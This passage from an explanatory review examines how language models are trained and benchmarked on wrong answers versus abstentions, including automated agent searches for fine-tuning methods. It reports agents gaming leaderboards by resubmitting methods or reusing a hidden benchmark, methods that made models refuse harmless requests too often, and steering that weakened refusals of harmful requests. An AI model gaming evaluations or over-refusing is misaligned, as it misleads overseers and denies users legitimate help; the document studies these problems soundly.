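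A small added component estimated each model's confidence from its internal state after it read the question. Confidence that a model states in words may be less reliable, since it tends to reflect how committed the model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. The method also needs a dependable grader. In the main experiment, a manual check of 3,600 answers found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers, mostly to hard questions, but too few to change any conclusion.

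### Repairs that keep abstention in training

Other researchers have had better results from letting models abstain than from having them report confidence. On mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalty with a method that rewards correctness and a good Brier score and then applies a threshold. The two did equally well when wrong answers lost no points, but the penalty gave higher scores whenever wrong answers lost points. The Brier-score method used confidence stated in words and gave correctness a weight of 1, so the comparison doesn't directly test the fix that Che and colleagues propose.

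Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, also trace the collapse to a fading learning signal, but they change the objective instead of removing abstention. In a maze task, a small network could head for a goal or take an easy route to a safe square. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal, a smaller amount f for reaching the safe square, and nothing for failing. With standard training, the network soon always took the safe route at every tested value of f from 0.3 upwards, but it hardly ever did so at 0.1.

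Their replacement maximises

(1 − f) × log(probability of success) + f × log(1 − probability of error)

When successes become ten times rarer, the logarithm gives each one ten times the weight, which offsets the weaker training signal. In practice the model must still succeed occasionally, because it learns nothing from a group containing only abstentions.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this objective with f = 0.8 cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the rate of right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. It also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than applying a threshold to reported confidence, again with confidence stated in words.

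But the new objective no longer matches the score. Suppose a model can set its probability of answering separately for each question. If its answer would be right with probability q, it maximizes the formula by answering with probability (1 − f) ÷ (1 − q), or always if that exceeds 1. The model therefore always answers questions above Chow's threshold, as it should. But with f = 0.8, it also answers a quarter of the time when it has only a 20% chance of being right.

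The AIME result is consistent with this. The final model answered at most 17.8% of all problems correctly and 8.9% incorrectly, so it was right on no more than 67% of the problems it answered, below the 80% that f = 0.8 requires. By the original score, it would do slightly worse than a model that always abstained, although most users would surely prefer it.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest instead starting training with high rewards for attempts and lowering them once the model is accurate enough to attempt the task at the lower reward. In the harder version of their logic task, models trained with the lower reward from the start gave the honest verdict only 20% to 47% of the time by the end. Models that started with the higher reward gave it 78% to 82% of the time. They did not test the equivalent for abstention, which would be to start with a small λ and raise it as accuracy improves. This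 would probably not help with questions the model cannot learn to answer, such as those about obscure facts absent from its training data.

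## Automated search for fine-tuning methods that reduce unsupported claims

A developer can over-optimise a measure without using it as a reward. If a team tries many training methods, scores each resulting model and keeps the best, the selection works like best-of-n sampling over methods instead of answers. AI agents have made this kind of search easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents proposed 1,601 fine-tuning methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including making claims that a provided source does not support.

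### How the agents searched

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short description of a method, and used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result to a shared leaderboard. The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model, so about three quarters of the methods trained the small model partly on its own outputs. Nearly two thirds of the methods also tried to protect the model's general abilities, with a KL penalty or by mixing in ordinary training data.

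For unsupported claims, the agents tried to improve Llama 3.2 3B's scores on five benchmarks. In RAGTruth, the model answers from a supplied passage and gets credit only if a detector finds no unsupported claims in the response. The model scored 57.7% before fine-tuning. Two more benchmarks use questions from LLM-AggreFact to test whether the model can tell if a document supports a claim. The last two extend these tasks to conversations with several turns.

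Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the agents' winning method for deception, but not the one for unsupported claims. The deception method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It trained the model to correct the false statement and accept the true one. A model that contradicted every statement would have failed on one prompt in each pair. The method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect scores. Anthropic puts the figure at between 26% and 96% across all ten failures.

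### Five benchmarks in one score

The agents' score starts from the share of the gap that a method closes on each benchmark:

share closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score)

Raising RAGTruth from 57.7% to 78.9%, for example, would close half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for five benchmarks is the fifth root of their product. If a method leaves any benchmark at or below its starting score, the overall score is zero. The table shows three hypothetical methods.

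| Share of the gap closed on each benchmark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An ordinary average would favour the method in the top row, even though that method doesn't improve the score on one benchmark. The geometric mean guards against extremal Goodhart on any single test. It also gives some protection against methods that merely shorten answers, because shorter answers would improve scores on RAGTruth but not on the tasks that involve judging whether a document supports a claim.

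However, the rule is very sensitive near zero. The benchmarks in the study had about 200 test examples on average. If the benchmark with no improvement were RAGTruth, one more acceptable response out of 200 would close about 1% of its gap and raise the overall score from 0 to 0.23.

Experiments on two other failures show why a single benchmark is not enough. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The team was scored on one benchmark and found a method that closed 71% of the gap there. On two benchmarks the agents had not seen, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

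Three other teams worked on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Each team optimised a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap. Each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, to the scores that team had not optimised. On two of the three benchmarks, the best-scoring methods closed 80% and 95% of the gap but made models refuse too many harmless requests. Methods that passed a check on such refusals closed 29% and 43%. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

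### Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores

Each reported winner had the highest of roughly 150 scores, so its score is biased upwards, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. This bias is an example of regressional Goodhart. Suppose a team tests 150 methods that do not change a model's true accuracy of 57.7%, and scores each on 200 questions. If the errors are independent, the luckiest method will appear to gain about 9 points and close more than a fifth of the gap. Requiring gains on five benchmarks makes such luck much rarer, but some bias remains. It also affects the study's comparison with 28 human researchers, whose ideas did less well than the agents' winners. The researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

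A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' runs, most often resubmission of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

A hidden benchmark gives a fairer estimate, because neither luck nor overfitting on the visible benchmarks carries over to it. For unsupported claims, the hidden benchmark was SummEdits, which tests whether a model can tell if a summary is consistent with its source. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. But SummEdits tests how well a model judges summaries, so a higher score doesn't show that the model's own answers contain fewer unsupported claims, or that they are still as detailed.

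Hidden benchmarks lose their value if agents can try them repeatedly. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an agent in another project that found that its held-out score was mostly noise. It kept testing new settings as "independent draws" because only its best result counted.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds open-ended conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour. A judge model rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. But because the rating depends on the worst behaviour, a model that says less has fewer chances to do badly.

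For two failures, the researchers also audited lower-ranked methods. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The methods near the middle achieved nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model, and the winners did little or no better. This looks like the levelling off that El-Mhamdi and Hoang predict for light-tailed errors, but four audited methods per failure are too few to distinguish it from slow improvement.

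### What the capability checks let through

To catch damage to other abilities, the study rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's score on any of three tests. A drop counted as significant if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. This rule addresses the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, in which optimising a proxy damages whatever the proxy leaves out, but it detects damage only to abilities that the three tests measure.

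- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The scoring takes whichever of the four letters the model considers most probable, so the model cannot abstain. This is forced-answer accuracy, and a model that had learned to refuse every factual question in normal use could still pass.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. A model that refused to do mathematics would fail it, but one that declined only factual questions would not.
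- IFEval checks whether a response obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a limit on length. It does not check whether the response contains anything useful.

None of the three assesses how many supported claims an answer contains, how often a model answers factual questions it could get right, or whether people would find its answers helpful.

The benchmarks for unsupported claims offer some further protection. RAGTruth's scoring includes a check on usefulness, and the agents' instructions stated that refusing, hedging or rejecting every claim could not raise the score. An empty answer should therefore fail, but a short one may still pass. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a ten-claim answer is free of errors 60% of the time, close to the untrained model's score, and a three-claim answer 86% of the time. Cutting seven claims would close nearly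 two thirds of the gap to a perfect score without making any individual claim more reliable. Wang, Yang and colleagues saw answers lose content in this way when they rewarded error-free answers about a supplied document. Counting supported claims before and after training would show whether it happened here.

The limits were loose even for abilities that the tests do cover. IFEval scores fell for the winning methods on all ten failures, and on five of them, including unsupported claims, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. All ten methods passed because, with only 200 prompts, the rule rejects a method only when the drop exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could be due to chance, but if the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times.

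A stricter limit of 5 points instead of 12 would take nearly six times as many prompts, or about 1,150, because confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the number of prompts. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would also help, because both answer the same questions.

Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have harmed capabilities that nobody measured.

### Refusing more as the easiest improvement

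In later experiments, the researchers added a check on refusals of harmless requests. They ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and used Petri to score ten kinds of misbehaviour together. These included misinformation and concealing uncertainty, but not claims that a supplied source does not support. The agents' submissions also had to pass checks for incoherent text, signs that the model knew it was being tested, and a significant decline on any of the ten scores.

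The check on refusals made a large difference. The table compares the best version of GLM-4-32B that passed every check with the highest-scoring version overall. Figures are shares of the gap closed, except in the last row.

| | Passed every check | Rejected for refusing too much |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 100) | 21.6 | 48.0 |
| Misinformation | 12% | 18% |
| Deception | 23% | 49% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 43% | 74% |
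| Helping with harmful requests | 9% | 43% |
| Child safety | 38% | 31% |
| Excessive refusal (1 is best, 10 is worst) | 1.05 | 1.87 |

Without the check, the agents would have delivered the second model, which looks more than twice as good. Every submission scoring between the two models also failed it. In the 72B run, all twelve rejected submissions that outscored the winner refused too often, and the four highest-scoring of these also got worse at school mathematics.

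Both winners only just passed. The GLM winner's excessive-refusal rating was 1.05, slightly worse than the untrained model's 1.01, and the lower end of its confidence interval lay exactly on the limit. This is a general weakness of pass-or-fail checks, because if refusing more often raises the main score, the highest-scoring model that passes will tend to be close to the limit. The IFEval results may have a similar cause, though fine-tuning on a narrow task often weakens instruction-following anyway.

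The researchers used the same check on refusals when Claude Sonnet 5 proposed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best accepted version closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

The check would still miss some ways of not answering. Its ratings came from the same adversarial conversations as the other scores, and the worst rating was for refusing a harmless request as potentially harmful. A model that answered ordinary factual questions with "I don't know" could therefore pass easily.

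### A3 and matched harmless requests

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier system from the same fellowship programme at Anthropic, included harmless requests in what it optimised. Its agent starts from one example of bad behaviour, works out what kinds of request provoke it, and writes both harmful requests and harmless counterparts. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, a harmful request might have the user reject a correct answer. In the harmless counterpart, the user corrects a real mistake and the model should give way. A model that never changed its mind would therefore score poorly.

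A3 tracked the rate of the targeted failure, the rate of overly defensive replies to harmless requests, and accuracy on two knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. It aimed to bring the failure rate below 5% and lose no more than one point on the knowledge tests, while keeping defensive replies as rare as possible. Minimising defensive replies gives a method credit for every one it avoids, even after it would have passed a fixed limit.

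With Qwen 2.5 7B, A3 came close to these targets. The fine-tuned model failed on 5.3% of sycophancy cases unlike those in training, and 1.1% of its replies to harmless requests were too defensive. On an independent sycophancy test, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. MMLU-Pro accuracy went from 52.9% to 52.4%, but the reported uncertainty of ±2.5 points was too large to reliably detect a one-point loss.

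The knowledge tests showed that settings that worked well for Qwen cut Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%. In response, A3 made ordinary examples 85% of the training data. After that change, the sycophancy rate fell by only slightly more than two points.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton did not study unsupported claims. A comparable test for such claims would pair each question that cannot be answered from a source with a similar one that can. This would expose unnecessary abstentions, but detecting a loss of detail would still require counting supported claims.

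### Truthfulness and the refusal of harmful requests

A model can also become more truthful and less safe at the same time. MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval would not reveal this because they are not designed to test how a model responds to dangerous requests. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) report such an effect in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, where they made models more truthful by steering (altering a model's internal activity as it generates text).

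The researchers found a steering direction by training a small add-on to Llama 3 8B on wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They then pushed the model's activity in the opposite direction with increasing strength. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests from two collections, AdvBench and StrongReject.

| Strength of steering | TruthfulQA accuracy | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, StrongReject |
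|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The strongest steering raised accuracy by about 12 points, but the model went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to complying with most of them. At a strength of 2, the loss of safety and the gain in accuracy were both small. Strong steering can disrupt a model's general behavior, which might itself weaken refusals, but the rise in accuracy suggests that the model had not simply stopped working. Two established steering methods for truthfulness also made Llama 3 8B more likely to comply with harmful requests.

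Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the effect to some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These heads contribute to both false answers and refusals, so suppressing the false answers also weakens the refusals.

Their remedy is for fine-tuning. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find features linked to refusal but not to false answers. At each training step, they remove the part of the update that would change the model along those features:

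protected update = original update − its projection onto the refusal features

They tested this by fine-tuning two models on harmless commonsense questions. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same lightweight technique without the protection. Task accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks.

| | Llama 3 8B: complied, AdvBench | Llama 3 8B: task accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B: complied, StrongReject | Qwen 2.5 7B: task accuracy |
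|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8% | 67.1% | 1.3% | 65.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.9% | 76.4% | 3.2% | 76.1% |
| Protected fine-tuning | 0.6% | 75.1% | 1.6% | 74.0% |

The protection prevented most or all of the increase in compliance and lowered task accuracy by one or two points. When the researchers protected randomly chosen features instead, Llama complied with 3.1% of the AdvBench requests, so the choice of features mattered. TruthfulQA scores also rose by about two points in both models. But ordinary fine-tuning had done little damage, and the training data were not meant to make the models more truthful. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the protection would prevent losses as large as those from steering, or whether it would work when the training is meant to reduce false or unsupported claims.

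The joint runs by Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that truthfulness and refusal need not conflict. The score for helping with harmful requests got worse most often, in 135 of the 340 scored versions of GLM-4-32B and 51 of the 227 versions of Qwen 2.5 72B. But significant declines on any score were rare, and 116 of the GLM versions and 141 of the Qwen versions improved on all ten scores. The agents in those runs had a reason to avoid the trade-off because harmful requests were part of the score. In the search for methods against unsupported claims, a loss of refusals would not have affected a method's place on the leaderboard.

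## How released models are scored on errors and abstentions

Developers compare released models on public benchmarks. If many benchmarks share a scoring rule, it can influence training across the industry, much as the leaderboard in Anthropic's study influenced what its agents looked for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual rule encourages models to guess. It gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", and abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date, and no chance if it abstains.

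Kalai and colleagues looked at ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer with invented facts in it. Adding a few special tests for hallucination would therefore not help much, in their view, because a model that admits ignorance would still lose on all the others. They want to change the existing benchmarks instead. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. This is Chow's rule turned around, with the penalty worked out from the threshold. (For a threshold of 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

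OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, uses two of the company's small models to illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The newer model answers 2 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the older one, o4-mini, but 49 points fewer incorrectly. It is therefore preferable if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right one does good. The newer model also abstains selectively. If o4-mini had abstained at random on just over half the questions, it would have got only about 12% right.

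OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy, so developers can resist the pressure Kalai and colleagues describe. They explain why a developer might train a model to guess, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in released models comes from benchmarks.

### Two measures that disagree

A benchmark that does penalise wrong answers is described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The two main measures are

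index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)
hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index is the average score per question at λ = 1, multiplied by 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all questions.

Suppose two models, X and Y, answer 100 questions each.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Index |
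|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 10 |
| Model Y | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 25% | 0 |

X scores better on the index, and Y scores much better on hallucination rate. But Y is no better at choosing which questions to answer. It is right on 50% of the questions it attempts, compared with 56% for X.

The hallucination rate gives even stranger results for the earlier example of three models with the same error rate. Model A, which had learned more, has a rate of 100% because it never abstains. The starting model also has a rate of 100%, although it made four times as many errors. Model C, which abstained indiscriminately, has the best rate, at 12%. The index ranks the models more sensibly, with scores of 80 for A, 50 for B, 20 for the starting model and 5 for C.

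Vague answers can improve both measures. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, but "25" counts as partially correct and carries no penalty. A model that rounds its figures when it is unsure can turn some wrong answers into partially correct ones without knowing any more.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a specialist news report, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%. The hallucination rate is actually the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro therefore got about 40% of all questions wrong, which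 is 88% of the 46% it didn't answer correctly.

### Who leads depends on the measure

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, having answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5, at its high setting, answered 39% correctly but about 49% wrongly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. They consider this rare in practice, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

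Scores have since risen a long way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. It has a different leader on each measure:

- Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.
- Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index (now called the net score), at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Fable 5.1 has 46.
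- Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

These figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%, and that Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Argon's index was no higher than 46, so Argon can't have got more than about 49% right. Compared with Carbon, Argon loses at least three right answers for each error it avoids.

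On the previous version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This need not be surprising, because, as Kalai and colleagues explain in their post, a model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. But a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, so readers can learn little from a low rate unless they also know the model's accuracy.

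### Did accuracy fall when errors fell?

Successive models from one developer show all the possible combinations of errors and abstentions. At Google, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested many models on two sets of short questions for *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Models answered one set from memory and the other with a web search tool. The team made the memory test hard by keeping only questions that five open models had all failed. The table counts every response that was neither right nor an abstention as wrong, so the wrong answers may include a few that the grader could not classify.

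| | From memory: right | From memory: wrong | With search: right | With search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.4% | 69.1% | 66.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 41.1% | 74.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2% | 36.9% | 65.0% | 8.1% |
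| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than its predecessor, and it hardly ever abstained. It resembles model A. GPT-5 mini is closer to model B. Answering from memory, it made fewer than a quarter as many errors as o4-mini, but its accuracy was 4 points lower. GPT-5's error rate was 10 points lower than o3's, and its accuracy was about 1 point lower. Claude 4.5 Opus abstained on half as many questions as Claude 4.1 Opus, but it gave no more right answers, and its error rate was nearly 19 points higher.

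With search, accuracy rose in all four pairs, and errors fell in three. A model that can look things up has another option besides guessing and abstaining, so it can reduce errors without answering fewer questions correctly. But these models differ in much more than their training against hallucination, so the comparison can't separate the causes.

The main score for the memory test is accuracy, which counts an abstention as a failure and so ranks GPT-5 mini below o4-mini. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under this measure, and that measuring accuracy only on the questions a model answers encourages abstention. They also publish F1, the harmonic mean of the two measures, on which GPT-5 mini leads slightly, 24.2 to 21.6.

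AA-Omniscience provides more recent pairs. Subtracting a model's index from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers. Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 56% and an index of 16 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 55% and 33 for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% to 22%, while accuracy barely changed.

Anthropic's recent models moved in the opposite direction. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both had an index of 43, but accuracy rose from 65% to 67%, which implies that wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24%. Rounding could affect a difference this small, but Anthropic reports the same change in the system card (a model's testing and safety document) for Mythos 5.1. On factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. It gives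 more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

That description shows what changed. A shorter claim, such as Anthropic's statement that hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, could mean that the model answers more questions correctly or that it abstains more often.

### Disqualifying answers that avoid the question

Abstentions are easy to count when each question has one short answer. In a long answer, a model can avoid errors without openly refusing by staying vague. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with a rule against this. Each of its 1,719 tasks has a document and a request, such as to summarise part of the document or answer a question about it. Judge models decide whether the document supports every claim, and one unsupported claim makes the whole response count as inaccurate.

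The judges also decide whether the response adequately addresses the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't, even when every claim is supported. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report full of statistics and case studies. The response says that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges, which the report supports but which tells the user almost nothing.

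Without the rule, such responses would get full marks, as they could under the binary reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used.

The effect on the first leaderboard was modest, with average scores for the nine models falling by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the gap between them was within the margin of error in both rankings.

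The effect is small partly because the rule is lenient. It disqualifies a response only if all three judges consider it inadequate, because Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove the worst responses and keep the focus on whether claims were supported. On a test set labelled by people, the three judges appear to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the inadequate responses. If so, the rule would have caught at most 19% of them, since all three judges must agree.

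A response that barely passes also scores as much as a thorough one. As with the binary reward, a model optimised for this benchmark would therefore score best by saying as little as the judges will accept. The second version of the benchmark, which is part of the FACTS Leaderboard, keeps the rule but replaces the judges with two newer models.

Another part of the FACTS Leaderboard checks for omissions more directly. For about 1,500 questions about images, people listed the essential facts that a good answer should contain. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers most of these facts and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (65% of answers against 59%) but covered the essential facts less often (60% against 68%). Their accuracy was similar, at 44% and 47%. Writing these lists takes far more work than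 asking a judge whether an answer is adequate, but it prevents vague answers from passing.

### One score or several

Developers can advertise accuracy if their model tends to guess, or hallucination rate if it tends to refuse. A single score that combines right and wrong answers makes this harder. GPT-5.5 once had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. But its index was only 20, against 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it got about 37% of the questions wrong.

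Kalai and colleagues believe that developers train towards whatever the main leaderboards reward. If so, building a penalty for wrong answers into the main score should matter more than reporting a second figure beside it. Some developers already use such a score. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the key measure was right answers minus wrong ones.

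However, a combined score has to give errors a weight. The AA-Omniscience index sets this weight, λ, at 1, which suits someone who considers an error as bad as a right answer is good. The table shows the scores of two leading models at other values of λ, calculated from the approximate shares of right and wrong answers worked out above.

| Points lost for a wrong answer (λ) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
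|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice if λ is below roughly 0.5, which might suit someone collecting ideas to check later. Carbon is better above that. At λ = 9, which might suit someone seeking advice on drug doses, Fable 5.1 does far worse than a model that never answers. A single index therefore can't rank the models correctly for both users.

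Combined scores can also hide important changes. The index was 43 for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although the newer model answered more questions. The overall FACTS score has a similar problem because it averages four benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall score, 68.8, compared with 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it scored 69.0 on FACTS Grounding, five points below the older model. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the four results separately and provide the average for convenience.

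Publishing the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers avoids most of these problems, because readers can then apply their own λ. This requires only two more numbers than the index. A leaderboard could still rank models by a combined score if it also showed the shares and the value of λ.

The shares only describe how a model behaves under one set of instructions, though. AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure follows those instructions but loses points on the index, which rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues' proposal deals with this by stating the threshold in each question and testing models at several thresholds. A single model could then score best at every threshold if it became more cautious as the stated penalty rose. The models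 that Mohamadi and colleagues tested in 2025 would mostly have failed such a test, since they hardly ever abstained even when the stated penalty was very large.
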